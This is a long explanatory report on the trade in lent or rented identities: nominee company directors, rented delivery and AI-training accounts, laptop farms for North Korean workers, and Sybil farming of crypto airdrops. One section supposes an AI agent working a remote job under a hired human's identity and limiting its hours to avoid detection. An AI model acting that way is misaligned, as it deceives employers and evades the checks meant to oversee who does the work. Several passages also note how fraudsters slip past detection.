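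In nearly three-quarters of the genuine offers, the provider also demanded photo identification from the owner. Such a provider follows the international rule and still keeps the owner's name off the public register. Police can find the owner by making the provider hand over its files, but this may be difficult if the company is in one country, the provider in a second and the owner in a third. Nominees came up most often in Singapore and Australia, but both countries require a resident director, so many of those offers may have been meant to satisfy that requirement.

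Nominees can earn very little. Mossack Fonseca, the Panamanian law firm at the centre of the 2016 Panama Papers leak, charged customers $150 a year for a nominee director. Its employee Leticia Montoya, who served as director for tens of thousands of companies, earned $6,000 a year. Six years later, an online database still listed her at more than 16,000 companies. If each had paid $150 in the same year, the fees would have come to $2.4 million, or 400 times her salary. A provider that can put one name on any number of companies needs few nominees and can easily replace any who ask for more money.

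The price rises steeply when the nominee takes on more risk. A provider in Vanuatu offered a "nominee beneficial owner", who would tell the bank that the business was theirs, for an estimated $2,800 plus 0.5% of the money passing through the account. A company that handled $1 million would pay $7,800. In the first experiment, a US provider told an apparent terrorist financier that it wouldn't consider putting someone's name on a Florida company for less than $5,000 a month.

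### Whether the remedies find the controller

An ordinary company register lists directors and shareholders, so a nominee can appear on it without anyone telling a lie. A beneficial ownership register asks who is behind them. Britain has had one since 2016. It covers anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or influences key decisions in some other way, as Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains. (Companies House is the British registrar.)

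For years, nobody checked the entries in Britain's register of company owners. One listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". After the 2020 explosion in Beirut's port, which killed more than 200 people, investigators learned that a British company, Savaro Limited, had been the go-between in the order for the ammonium nitrate that exploded. The register named its owner as Marina Psyllou, a company officer in Cyprus, but she told journalists she was acting for somebody else. Nielson and Sharman thought it very unlikely that Britain would punish her for the false entry.

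Ownership registers may even increase demand for nominees. Providers in countries with registers mentioned nominees in 3.2% of exchanges, compared with 1.8% elsewhere. Owners may be more likely to want a nominee when their own names would otherwise appear on a register, but countries where nominees are common may also be more likely to set up a register. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

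Britain began requiring directors and declared controllers to prove their identity on 18 November 2025. A year later, the registrar had verified people in more than 12 million appointments and corrected personal data over 75,000 times, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). Salvador (2026) reported in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* that 88.1% of companies had complied by 11 November 2026 and another 11.4% were on their way to compliance or enforcement. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first prosecutions in September.

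These checks should stop some old tricks. Campaigners once found a British company whose papers carried the signature of a Russian director who had been dead for three years. Verified people also receive a personal code to use in all their roles, which should make it easier to spot someone who directs hundreds of companies. But Companies House presents verification as a defence against fake and stolen identities, and Psyllou could pass the check because she used her own identity. If invented names no longer work, hidden owners may even pay more to use real people's names.

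The United States has moved in the opposite direction. A law that Congress passed in 2021 required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, naming the people behind any nominees rather than the nominees themselves. The Treasury started collecting reports in January 2024. In March 2025 it exempted every company formed in the United States, which removed more than 99% of the companies the law had covered. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, but they don't have to name owners who are US persons. The reports relied on companies to tell the truth, so they would have missed many determined liars, but the owner of a domestic company can now stay hidden without lying. The first experiment also found that providers in the United States were the least likely to demand certified identification.

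FATF tightened its standard on nominees in March 2022 and gave countries three options. They can make nominees disclose their status and the person they act for, with the status on public record. They can license professional nominees and have them report that person to the authorities. Or they can ban nominees. FATF also told countries to look at foreign companies with a strong enough link to their territory, because a Cypriot nominee for a British company can otherwise escape regulation in both countries. EU rules due to apply from July 2027 will also require nominees to disclose whom they represent. Under these disclosure rules, nominees must say who controls the company, but someone still has to detect false answers.

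| Remedy | Does it verify the named person? | Does it find the controller? |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership register without identity checks | No | Only if the company tells the truth |
| UK identity verification | Yes | Only if the company declares the right person |
| US reporting since March 2025 | Not for domestic companies | Not for domestic companies |
| FATF's 2022 standard on nominees | Depends on national law | Asks for the controller, but relies on disclosure and enforcement |
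| New Zealand's reforms from 2014 | Identifies a resident director | Not directly, but makes lending a name riskier |

New Zealand's reforms after the GT Group scandals have the most encouraging record. Companies now need a director who lives in New Zealand (or, in some cases, Australia), and the register records the director's date of birth. These rules alone wouldn't have stopped GT Group from using Lu Zhang, who lived in Auckland. But the government also brought providers under its money-laundering rules and set up a 17-member team to inspect them and investigate suspicious companies. When Nielson and Sharman formed a company there in 2018, they found local providers unwilling to act as nominee directors because of the liability.

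New Zealand companies seem to have been used significantly less in international crime since the reforms, even though the changes affected less than 1% of the 550,000 companies on the register. Nobody has measured how much of that crime moved to companies registered elsewhere, the way Sark's nominees moved abroad after 1999.

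## Rented accounts in delivery and remote work

A nominee director can serve thousands of companies because the job involves almost no work, whereas a food-delivery account earns money only when someone makes deliveries. In Britain, that person is sometimes a migrant who has no right to work there and pays a legal courier for the use of an account. The rule here reserves work for people with the right immigration status, not for humans as such, but the deal has the same parts as Daniel's, with the legal courier as the holder and the migrant as the renter.

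### From sign-up to payday

Mendonça, Clark and Kougiannou studied these deals in one English city in 2021 and 2022 and described them in The Conversation. They got to know seven undocumented riders and interviewed 25 account holders, three of whom rented out accounts. The sample is large enough to show how renting works but too small to estimate how common it is.

The account holder signs up with a platform such as Deliveroo or Uber Eats by proving a right to work, passing a criminal record check and giving bank details. A rider finds the account through relatives, friends or a Facebook advert, which sometimes includes a bike and helmet for an extra fee. The rider then makes the deliveries, and the holder supplies a selfie if the app requires one. The platform pays the holder, who keeps the rent and passes on the rest.

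Advertised rents were typically between £55 and £100 a week. One holder, whom the researchers call Sam, charged £70 and said it gave him "some pocket money to be more comfortable". The lowest reported price came later, in June 2025, when The Sun found accounts on offer for as little as £40 a week, according to the BBC's *Food delivery apps to tighten checks to stop illegal workers*.

The undocumented riders kept between £900 and £1,500 a month after paying for the account and their gear, and many worked 80 to 115 hours a week. A rider working those hours would have made between about £1.80 an hour (lowest income, longest hours) and £4.30 an hour (highest income, shortest hours), when the minimum wage for most adults was £9.50. Sam's £70 a week comes to roughly £300 a month, or between a sixth and a quarter of what a rider would have kept without it. Without the rent, the best-paid rider would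 still have made about £5.20 an hour, so the rent accounts for a small part of the gap between the riders' pay and the minimum wage.

A holder could earn far more than £70 a week by riding, but some accept that rent because, as in the rent model, they give up almost nothing by renting the account out. A courier can register with several platforms, ride for one and rent out the others. Sam also rented out accounts that friends and relatives had opened for him, and they had presumably never planned to ride.

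The right to send a substitute made rented accounts hard to spot. The platforms treat couriers as self-employed, and a self-employed courier may send someone else to do the job. So a customer who notices that the person at the door doesn't match the photo in the app can't tell whether anything is wrong. Deliveroo and Uber Eats required substitutes to have the right to work but left the account holder to check. Mark, a courier who also worked for a union, told the researchers that this checking was "not going to happen because it's too much hassle".

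The platforms also had a legal reason not to restrict riders' use of substitutes. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Deliveroo riders had no right under European human rights law to make the company bargain with their union, mainly because people who can freely send a substitute are not in an employment relationship. A platform that insisted on approving every rider might have weakened its case that riders were not in such a relationship.

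### Why the rider has more to fear than the holder

In Daniel's deal, the company handles the money and worries that he will take back the account. A rider who rents an account is in a much weaker position, because the holder receives the money first. If the holder keeps a week's earnings, the rider can't sue or go to the police without admitting to illegal work. The holder can also lock the rider out at any time, perhaps because someone else has offered more rent. Mario, one of the undocumented riders, said he lived "in constant anxiety" about this. Each time he was locked out, he had to spend unpaid hours looking for another account.

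Riders therefore tended to rent accounts from several people at once, and preferred relatives or people they had known before coming to Britain. Like the hidden owners of property, they wanted someone who was unlikely to cheat them.

Some riders told the researchers about abuse and coercion by people who threatened to withhold their pay or report them. On social media, other couriers, who had the right to work, threatened to expose the undocumented riders, whom they blamed for their own reduced pay and hours. Some injured riders may avoid treatment and keep working because an accident can bring them to the attention of the authorities. Edu, who was paying off the debt from his journey to Britain, said he was often hungry while delivering food.

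### From voluntary checks to a legal duty

From 2024 Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat voluntarily checked that account holders and their registered substitutes had the right to work. Holders who rented out accounts illegally had an obvious reason not to register their substitutes. The UK government's *Delivery firms to bolster rider security checks to stop illegal working* (2025) credits the checks with helping the firms act on thousands of accounts, but ministers complained that account sharing continued.

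On 30 June 2025 the three firms promised more facial checks within 90 days. Just Eat, for example, would move from monthly checks to daily ones. Three weeks later, the Home Office agreed to tell them which hotels were housing asylum seekers (*New operational partnership with delivery giants to combat illegal working*, 2025). Asylum seekers generally can't work for their first 12 months in Britain, so an account in regular use near one of these hotels might be a rented one.

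Until 1 October 2026, the law required companies to check only their employees' right to work, which left out most couriers. The duty that took effect that day covers gig workers and any substitutes they use, according to *Right to work compliance expands beyond employees* (Malik, Moncrieff and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm DLA Piper. Where a worker can send a substitute, the company must also keep verifying identities after the work has started.

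A company can face a penalty of up to £45,000 per illegal worker for a first breach and £60,000 for a repeat, according to Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026). The first-breach maximum is more than twelve years' rent at Sam's price. Deliberate breaches can lead to prison.

Two features weaken the duty. It applies only to arrangements that began on or after 1 October, so it doesn't automatically cover couriers who signed up earlier. And a company that carries out the prescribed checks and keeps the evidence avoids the penalty even if someone turns out to be working illegally. Platforms therefore have a strong reason to do the checks properly, but a weaker reason to look for rented accounts that pass them.

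British law now puts most of the pressure on the company, and the usual punishment for an account holder is losing the account. Singapore also prosecutes people who lend accounts. Tan (2026), in *5 charged over offences involving illegal food delivery work*, reported charges against five men in November, including two foreigners accused of delivering food through Singaporeans' accounts and men accused of helping others to work illegally.

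### No count of rented accounts

Nobody has shown that account renting in Britain has fallen. The platforms removed thousands of accounts, which may mean that the checks work well or that renting was very common. Removing an account also doesn't necessarily remove the rider, since the riders interviewed already rented accounts from several people in case they lost one.

Business Quarter reported that immigration officers made 635 visits and 635 arrests across warehousing, distribution and delivery in the six months to June 2026. Visits had risen by 147% in a year and arrests by 70%, so arrests per visit had fallen from about 1.5 to 1. That could mean that fewer people were working illegally, or that officers had started visiting places where they were less likely to find illegal workers. The figures don't separate food couriers from warehouse staff, and they end before the new duty began.

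If the checks were making usable accounts scarce, rents should have risen. The £40 rent that The Sun found in 2025 was below the range from 2021 and 2022, but the newspaper was quoting the cheapest offers, and the firms had not yet stepped up their facial checks. No rents seem to have been published since that change. The new duty is also only two months old, and many couriers started before it applied.

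### What happens to riders who lose their accounts

Nando Sigona and Stefano Piemontese, who study migration at the University of Birmingham, argue that the crackdown harms people who already have few choices. Their example in *Crackdown on ‘illegal work’*, published by the university, is Ibrahim, who came from Sudan on a visa to work in social care. When the Home Office revoked his employer's licence to sponsor foreign workers, he had 60 days to find another care job. He didn't find one, so he began delivering food on someone else's account. He has since applied for asylum and can stay in Britain while he waits for a decision, but he isn't allowed to work.

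Immigration raids in the Birmingham area rose 79%, from 195 in the last nine months of the previous government to 349 in the first nine months of the new one. Riders now avoid one another, and the places where they used to gather have emptied. This shows that they are afraid of being seen, but not how many have stopped working or whether they have moved to worse jobs. Some depend on e-bikes to cover longer distances as delivery fees fall, but police checks on e-bikes often turn into immigration checks. Riders also described platforms suspending them without an explanation or a way to appeal.

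Ministers reply that illegal work exposes migrants to exploitation, lowers other workers' wages and helps smugglers sell places on small boats. Mendonça, Clark and Kougiannou also called for stronger oversight of account renting, because they had seen it leave riders open to abuse. The other group of researchers also talked to riders at length, but fears the effects of enforcement.

Much of the disagreement is about what a rider can do after losing an account. Stopping a rental frees the rider from an abusive account holder but also takes away the rider's income. A rider waiting for the right papers, as Edu was, might do better with a short delay than with years of renting. Ibrahim had no legal way to earn money, so permission to work would have removed his reason to rent, just as helping people claim a benefit makes them less willing to rent out their identities. Ministers would object that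 granting permission to work might also encourage more people to make the journey.

### The market in AI-training accounts

In much remote work, unlike food delivery, nobody ever sees the person doing the job. One example is AI training, in which companies pay people to write and judge examples for a model to learn from. Outlier, owned by the data company Scale AI, recruits around the world but pays according to local wages. An account registered in Spain or Canada can therefore earn much more for the same task than one registered in Kenya or India.

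For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, the journalists Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers went undercover in the resulting black market, first posing as a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number, who had found them through a chat group with about 1,000 members, offered to open an Outlier account using their documents. He said he got ten accounts a day ready for work. The journalists broke off contact when the platform asked for a photo of their ID.

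They then posed as a Romanian account owner and offered 40% of the earnings to whoever did the work. Six people in Kenya responded. One called the offer "not bad" but said the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. If an account paid $35 an hour, a worker on a 40% share would get $14 and the owner $21 for lending a name. Sam, by contrast, took perhaps a fifth of what his riders earned. Wage differences between countries probably explain much of the gap between the owner's share and Sam's. An account owner in a rich country can keep most of the pay and still offer more than the worker could earn at home.

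Buying an account outright proved riskier. A seller offered the journalists an account for $70 and said it paid $35 an hour. They paid him, plus another $30 for software he said they needed. He then demanded $50 more and never handed over the account. The price should have been a warning, because no one with a working account would normally sell it for two hours' pay.

The platform catches some of these deals. A man who said he managed a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he couldn't work out why. An American student who worked for Outlier in Germany had also noticed more bans. Outlier told the journalists that it verifies every contributor's identity and monitors behaviour on the platform. When they asked whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work, it did not answer directly.

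### Americans who lend their names to North Korean workers

North Korea exploits the same weakness on a much larger scale. Sanctions largely prevent its citizens from working for foreign companies, so its government has thousands of programmers apply for remote jobs under other people's identities. The US Treasury put the proceeds at nearly $800 million in 2024, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

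An American employer usually mails a laptop to a new employee's home. The North Korean worker therefore needs someone in the United States to receive it and keep it online for use from abroad. Prosecutors call a home with many of these laptops a laptop farm.

The closest match to identity renting is a case from Georgia, in which Alexander Travis, Jason Salazar and Audricus Phagnasay lent their own identities to overseas workers. They let the workers write CVs in their names, get through video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting, and open bank accounts for the wages. The men also looked after the laptops. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*, updated in March 2026, the employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries. Travis, then serving in the US Army, received at least $51,397, Salazar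 at least $4,500 and Phagnasay at least $3,450.

The court ordered Travis to forfeit $193,265, Salazar $409,876 and Phagnasay $681,926. Those sums add up to almost exactly the total salaries, so each man seems to have lost an amount equal to the wages employers paid in his name. If so, Travis had kept about 27% of that amount, Salazar about 1% and Phagnasay about half of 1%.

In most of the large cases, the workers used the identities of people who didn't know, and paid other Americans to host the laptops. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who helped run one such operation from New Jersey, received sentences of 108 and 92 months. The group used the identities of more than 80 people to get jobs at more than 100 companies, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, updated in April 2026. The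 scheme cost the companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. One overseas member also took from a defence contractor's files technical data that the government restricts for military reasons.

Christina Chapman of Arizona ran a larger laptop farm. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison for a scheme that reached more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that she had charged the workers $176,850 for her help.

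| Case | Whose identities | Money the scheme brought in | Paid to helpers in the US | Helpers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travis, Salazar and Phagnasay | Their own | About $1.28 million | At least $59,347 | About 5% |
| The Wangs and four others | More than 80 stolen ones | More than $5 million | Nearly $700,000 | Up to 14% |
| Chapman | Stolen | More than $17 million | $176,850 | About 1% |

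The helpers' shares are far below the 50% or 60% that owners of AI-training accounts can keep. The North Koreans may have been better at bargaining. They were an experienced organisation dealing with people who probably didn't know what a programmer earns, and who couldn't have done the job themselves. Salazar and Phagnasay may also have thought they were taking very little risk. The US attorney in Georgia said the payments seemed to the men like "easy money".

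Sentences vary widely. Travis received 12 months. Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, who also ran laptop farms, received 18 months each. They were the seventh and eighth such operators to go to prison in 2026, according to Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms*. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen American identities that workers used at 40 companies, received 60 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*.

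The latest large case became public in October 2026. Otto (2026) reported in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* that prosecutors had charged 14 people over jobs at more than 70 companies, which had paid about $3 million. Prosecutors allege that the group filed false employment records in the names of more than 25 identity theft victims, and that one American lent his own name and a fake driving licence. Agents also searched more than 40 homes in Texas, and the authorities seized about 187 computers and other devices. Greig (2026) noted in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that the Justice Department didn't answer when asked whether the searches were connected to the arrests. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped the investigators, expected the raids to have a limited, mostly local effect.

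On the day of the announcement, the FBI warned that the workers were relying more on paid helpers because employers had got better at detecting them. Its *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) lists what Americans now do for money, including appearing on camera, attending interviews and giving fingerprints or urine samples. Stricter checks therefore seem to have increased demand for real people, and they may do the same for nominee directors. A willing helper also suits the workers better than a stolen identity because no victim will discover a strange tax record and complain.

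The workers look for people who are short of money, and the FBI reports that some have threatened Americans with violence to keep them involved. Greig quotes the FBI's warning that the workers have also hired people to intimidate laptop-farm operators at home.

### What an agent would need from the human

An AI agent can't use Sam's delivery account, because somebody has to carry the food. It could do many AI-training tasks, but the client is paying for human judgement and may notice if the answers look like a model's. A remote programming job suits an agent best of the three. The employer wants working code, and sees only a face on a screen, a laptop at a plausible address and a bank account in the right name. If an agent replaced the programmer, the human helper could keep supplying these, and the employer would see no difference as long as the code was good.

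Some workers in the North Korean schemes get a job and then hire freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria to do it for a fraction of the salary, according to the FBI warning that Greig quotes. An AI agent could replace those freelancers for less money. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reported that investigators at the security company Nisos had infiltrated a group that was already combining AI-assisted interviews with an American laptop farm.

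An agent's working hours might also expose it. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning by several governments, tells online platforms to look for accounts that stay logged in for unusually long periods or record unnaturally long working hours. An agent that worked through the night would show both signs, so its operator would have to limit its hours to avoid detection, losing some of its advantage over a human.

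The comparison is imperfect because the North Korean workers have a government behind them, while an agent's operator would usually have no hired enforcers. But the operator could afford to pay much more for the use of someone's name. If an agent had held the jobs in Phagnasay's name, its operator could have paid him ten times as much and still kept about 95% of the wages, before the cost of running the agent.

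## Airdrops and the sale of verified accounts

The Americans who lent their names to North Korean programmers had to attend interviews and give fingerprints. Most airdrops involve no such checks. The project behind an airdrop usually sends tokens to any account that has used its software enough. Anyone can create another account in a second by having a program generate a new pair of keys, so a person can seek a second payment without renting someone else's identity.

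Suppose a project promises $500 in tokens to every account that makes ten transactions, and the fees come to $5 per account. One account earns its owner $495, and a hundred earn $49,500. The project could remove the incentive to open extra accounts by paying in proportion to the money each account moves, because splitting $10,000 among a hundred accounts would then gain nothing. But most of the tokens would go to the rich. To pay people equally, a project has to count people, but blockchains observe "account addresses, not people", according to a founder of the Starknet network quoted in *Platform Building with Fake Users* (2024).

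### What Douceur proved

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed why better tests don't solve this. It describes a computer that receives only messages from other participants and is meant to accept one identity from each. Without a trusted authority to vouch for participants, the computer can either test newcomers itself or accept those that others vouch for.

The test might be a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. The weakest honest participant has to be able to solve it, so an attacker with 50 times as much power can pass as 50 participants. The computer also has to test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker can use the same machine to solve one puzzle after another and pass as any number of participants.

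Vouching is no safer, because if a newcomer needs ten participants to vouch for them, ten attackers working together can admit as many invented participants as they like. Even a single weak attacker can exploit honest participants who run their tests at different times, by using one name with the first ten and another with the next ten. Among 10,000 honest participants, the attacker can gain 1,000 identities this way.

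Douceur concluded that a system without an authority is safe only if everyone has nearly equal resources, all the tests happen at once, and newcomers need more vouchers than there are attackers. He thought no large system could meet these conditions. Idena came closest to the second condition by testing all its users at once. The activity that airdrops require is a weak test by his standards, because the same money can pass through one account after another.

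A trusted authority that certifies one identity per person solves the problem he described, in which one party pretends to be many, but it doesn't stop one party from directing many real people.

### Tracing the money behind Arbitrum's accounts

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain more cheaply. In March 2023 it announced an airdrop for addresses (blockchain accounts) that had earned at least three points for past activity. The analytics company Nansen helped design the airdrop. According to its paper *An on-chain distribution model for the Arbitrum community*, 625,143 addresses qualified, about 28% of those that had ever moved money onto the network.

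Arbitrum first tried to weed out farmers, people who run many accounts to collect airdrops. Its published method, *Sybil detection*, uses the fact that a new address has to get money for fees from somewhere. A farmer with a hundred addresses often funds them all from one and later sends the proceeds back to it. Arbitrum made one graph of all transfers between addresses and another linking each address to its first funder and to the recipient of its last transfer. It split these graphs into clusters and looked for suspicious patterns, such as more than 20 addresses passing money among themselves. Arbitrum then treated all the accounts in such a cluster as a single recipient, according to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Sybil account*.

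This method traces who funds an account and who collects from it, so unlike an iris scan, it gives evidence of who controls the account and who benefits from it. Banks can trace money through ordinary accounts in the same way, but any outsider can trace it on a blockchain.

The method works poorly when money passes through an exchange. Everyone who withdraws from Binance, a large crypto exchange, may receive money from the same Binance address. Arbitrum had to leave exchanges out of its graphs to avoid mistaking thousands of strangers for one farmer, but that let farmers hide by funding their accounts through exchanges.

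X-explore and WuBlockchain's *Advanced Analysis For Arbitrum Airdrop* (2023) found 148,595 Sybil addresses that had passed the airdrop's screening. They were due about 253 million tokens, or 21.8% of the total. Over five days in August 2022, 2,997 of these addresses withdrew almost exactly the same amount from Binance, about $2 each. Thousands of unrelated people are unlikely to have done this by chance. The 2,997 addresses qualified for 1.83 million tokens, which traded above $1 each when the airdrop opened.

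The analysis also attributes 47.96% of the tokens to 279,328 "same-person" addresses, a larger but less reliable figure. These addresses were grouped because they often sent one another money. The groups averaged fewer than five addresses, so a couple who split their bills could have counted as one person. X-explore and WuBlockchain gave no error rate. They noted that projects have a reason to be lenient with farmers, whose activity makes a network look popular before its tokens go on sale.

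Another approach compares how addresses behave and ignores the money. Bartnicki and Chudziak (2026), in *Compression-Based Behavioral Similarity for Open-World Sybil Discovery on Ethereum*, turned each address's history into a string of symbols for the timing and type of its transactions. They then compressed pairs of histories with gzip, a common file-compression program. If two addresses run the same script, the second history adds little to the size of the compressed file. In their best comparison, a random pair of Sybil addresses was more alike than a random pair of ordinary ones about 84% of the time. That is accurate enough to help find suspects, but not to prove that an address is a Sybil. The method also depends on farmers reusing scripts, so it should work poorly against people who operate their own accounts on someone else's instructions.

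### LayerZero's offer to farmers who confessed

LayerZero makes software for sending messages between blockchains, and almost 6 million addresses had used it by May 2024. Its *Addressing Sybil Activity* (2024) gave farmers 14 days to turn themselves in. Those who did would keep 15% of their tokens, "no questions asked". After that, LayerZero would publish a list of the farmers it had identified, who would get nothing. Finally, it would invite the public to report the rest, and anyone who exposed a farmer would receive 10% of that farmer's tokens.

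A farmer who cares only about the average payout does better by confessing only if the chance of getting caught is above 85%. The offer also applied to each address separately, so a farmer could confess to the poorly hidden ones and stay quiet about the rest, though investigators might use the confessed addresses to find the others.

LayerZero's chief executive said that the owners of up to 100,000 addresses had come forward by 13 May, four days before the deadline (ForkLog, 2024). The company then published a list of about 800,000 suspected addresses, 13% of the total (Qureshi, *LayerZero Labs Identifies 800,000 Potential Sybil Addresses in Public List*). It had cut the list from more than 2 million to avoid penalising genuine users. The chief executive later estimated the number of farming addresses at roughly 1 million and the number of tokens redirected to other users at almost 10 million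 (The Defiant, *LayerZero Announces 1.28 Million Wallets Are Eligible*).

These numbers don't measure quite the same thing as Arbitrum's, because LayerZero counted worthless activity, such as sending one cent back and forth, as well as multiple accounts. It told users, "If you think you are a sybil, you are most likely a sybil." Under this broader definition, someone with a single account could count as a sybil.

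The bounties led to false accusations. LayerZero's *Sybil report* required informants to list at least 20 addresses and explain how they knew that one party controlled them. But accusing strangers cost nothing, and ForkLog reported that some people wanted accusers removed for knowingly false reports. LayerZero's chief executive proposed a deposit of about $60 per report. A farmer who had missed the deadline and expected to be caught could presumably still have profited by having a friend report the addresses and share the 10% bounty.

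Porobov's proposal for measuring the cost of forging an identity uses a similar offer in an auction. An organisation sets up a pool of money and pays anyone who has passed a given identity check to destroy their verified account. The payment starts low and rises slowly. When people suddenly start cashing out large numbers of accounts, the organisation records the current payment as the price of forgery.

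The size of the pool matters because an attacker has fixed costs. Suppose it costs $150 to set up an attack and $8 to get each account through the check. At a payment of $10 per account, a $500 pool buys 50 accounts and the attacker loses $50. A $1,000 pool buys 100 accounts and the attacker makes $50. Porobov argues that the measurement is the same whether those accounts belong to bots or to real people who took a bribe. But the account is lost in the process, so the auction would show the cost of using an identity once and reveal little about the cost of renting it for a year.

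### Linea's verified humans

Linea, an Ethereum network started by the software company Consensys, asked airdrop participants for "proof of humanity". In spring 2024 it had to pause the distribution because a check meant for one user was producing approvals for many, according to CoinGape's *Consensys-Backed Linea Suffered Sybil Attack, Delays LXP Mint* (2024). Linea began cancelling the bad approvals.

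That left 1,297,203 addresses. Polk's *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* describes how Nansen checked them again, looking for addresses that behaved almost identically. Its first pass flagged 654,443, just over half. Many ordinary users have several accounts, so Nansen raised its thresholds to target operations that typically had around 20 connected addresses. This reduced the list to 516,960 addresses, or 39.85% of those checked, and Linea announced their exclusion in January 2025. Nansen dropped the other 137,483 from the list because it chose to tolerate small farmers rather than risk excluding honest people. Linea let users dispute the decisions. Nansen keeps its exact method secret and gives no error rate, so outsiders can't check how well this worked.

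Linea's *Check Proof of Humanity* explains that the evidence Linea accepted included biometrics, identity documents and an account's transaction history. A farmer can manufacture a transaction history, so it would be wrong to conclude that 40% of people who pass identity checks sell their accounts.

Dune, a blockchain data company, valued Linea's September 2025 airdrop at about $218 million. Linea split it among 749,662 addresses, an average of $291 each. One of the accepted biometric credentials cost $1 plus a transaction fee, according to Privado ID's *First private biometric proof of uniqueness on Linea blockchain*. A farmer who needed a different person's face for each account could have paid each person $50 and still kept most of the average payout.

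### Hiring someone to pass the check

Binance's staff had a better sample of verified people, because since 2022 the exchange has offered a non-transferable token to customers who have passed its identity check. It later ran an airdrop for holders of the token. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 193,701 addresses from that airdrop, of which Binance had judged 23,240 to be Sybils. Since each customer could get only one token, a cluster of these addresses suggests that one party controlled accounts opened in different people's names. The study doesn't establish whether the identity documents were forged or stolen, or whether the people named in them sold the accounts.

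The team had removed some kinds of address, including those active for more than a year, so the 12% isn't an estimate for all of Binance's verified customers either. Binance took back the suspects' rewards, let them appeal, and counted those who didn't as confirmed cases. Someone who had sold an account would have no reason to appeal, but neither would an honest customer who had lost a trivial reward or hadn't noticed the loss.

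Liu and colleagues trained a model on these cases, using details such as the time between an address's first funding and its first airdrop activity. The model caught 92% of the addresses Binance had identified as Sybils, and about 94% of the addresses it flagged were among them. In a million addresses with the same share of Sybils, it would wrongly flag roughly 6,700. The real error rate could be higher, because Binance had found its original suspects partly by clustering, and the model may have learned to repeat mistakes from that clustering.

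A buyer who wants a verified exchange account can advertise for someone to open it. The recruit sends in a passport, turns their head for the camera and collects a fee. The account uses the buyer's email address and phone number from the start, so the buyer doesn't have to trust the recruit with a password. The security company CertiK investigated this trade in 2022 and found people who would pass an identity check for as little as $8. Most were in poorer countries, and recruits from countries that banks consider low-risk cost more. Some earned up to $500 a week as the public face of a crypto project.

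Fake accounts are much cheaper where a service asks only for a phone number. University of Cambridge researchers tracked the price of text-message verification for a year to July 2025 and found that it averaged about 26 cents for an American number and 10 cents for a British one. Requiring a human therefore raises the price at least 30-fold, to $8, which is still very little to pay for a share of an airdrop like Linea's.

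### World IDs for sale in China

World's scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises. Software converts the iris pattern into a string of digits called the iris code and compares it with the codes of everyone who registered earlier. Two photographs of the same eye never match perfectly, so the software looks for codes that differ in unusually few places. The company told Quartz in 2023 that the Orb promptly deletes its images and sends out no personal data except a message containing the code. A person who passes receives a World ID and, in many countries, free tokens.

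In May 2023, two months before the Worldcoin token launched, people in China wanted a share but couldn't register. ForkLog's *Worldcoin to bolster security to tackle the biometric black market* reproduces the post by the Chinese news site BlockBeats that drew attention to the resulting trade. The post said buyers were paying "$30 or cheaper" for iris scans from Cambodian villages and Africa to collect a $20 reward. Many outlets repeated this story, but some parts of it are better supported than others.

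| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Sellers offered access to World's app | CoinDesk saw listings on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site |
| The scans came from Cambodia and Kenya | Social media posts |
| A scan cost $30 or less | BlockBeats; some reports said from $20 |
| Some World IDs ended up in other people's apps | The company admitted several hundred cases |
| Buyers went on to collect the tokens | None published |

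CoinDesk (2023) attributed the claim about Cambodia and Kenya to the social media posts, and No BS Bitcoin's *Black Market for Worldcoin Credentials Pops Up in China* quotes its description of the Taobao listings. According to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*, BlockBeats didn't say whether the scans were genuine or had worked. The company denied that anyone was trading iris scans, but acknowledged that people had passed the check and had their World IDs sent to somebody else's app. Buterin described this weakness, in which a person holds up a code from another person's phone. So at least some real people's verifications were sold.

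The Block reported that 1.7 million people had signed up by then, so several hundred cases is a very small share. But these are only the cases the company detected, and it had an obvious interest in a low number. The company told The Block that it planned to contain the problem, and it later introduced ways to verify the original person again.

Buyers who paid $30 for a $20 reward were probably betting that it would be worth more once the token launched. In July 2023, new users in Kenya received 25 tokens, worth about $50. The person in Cambodia or Kenya who sold the account may have received much less than the $30 the buyer in China paid, but nobody seems to have reported what the middleman gave them.

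The sale prices also can't be compared directly with Daniel's $30 a month. A World ID sold once for $30 and used for a year costs the buyer $2.50 a month, but no one tracked how long buyers kept the accounts. Some buyers might have collected a single reward and abandoned the account, while others might have lost it the first time the app asked to scan the original holder's face. The sales show that some people will give up a verified identity for a small sum. Showing that a renter can keep control would require records of repeated payments to the same people, or of the same holders returning for repeated checks.

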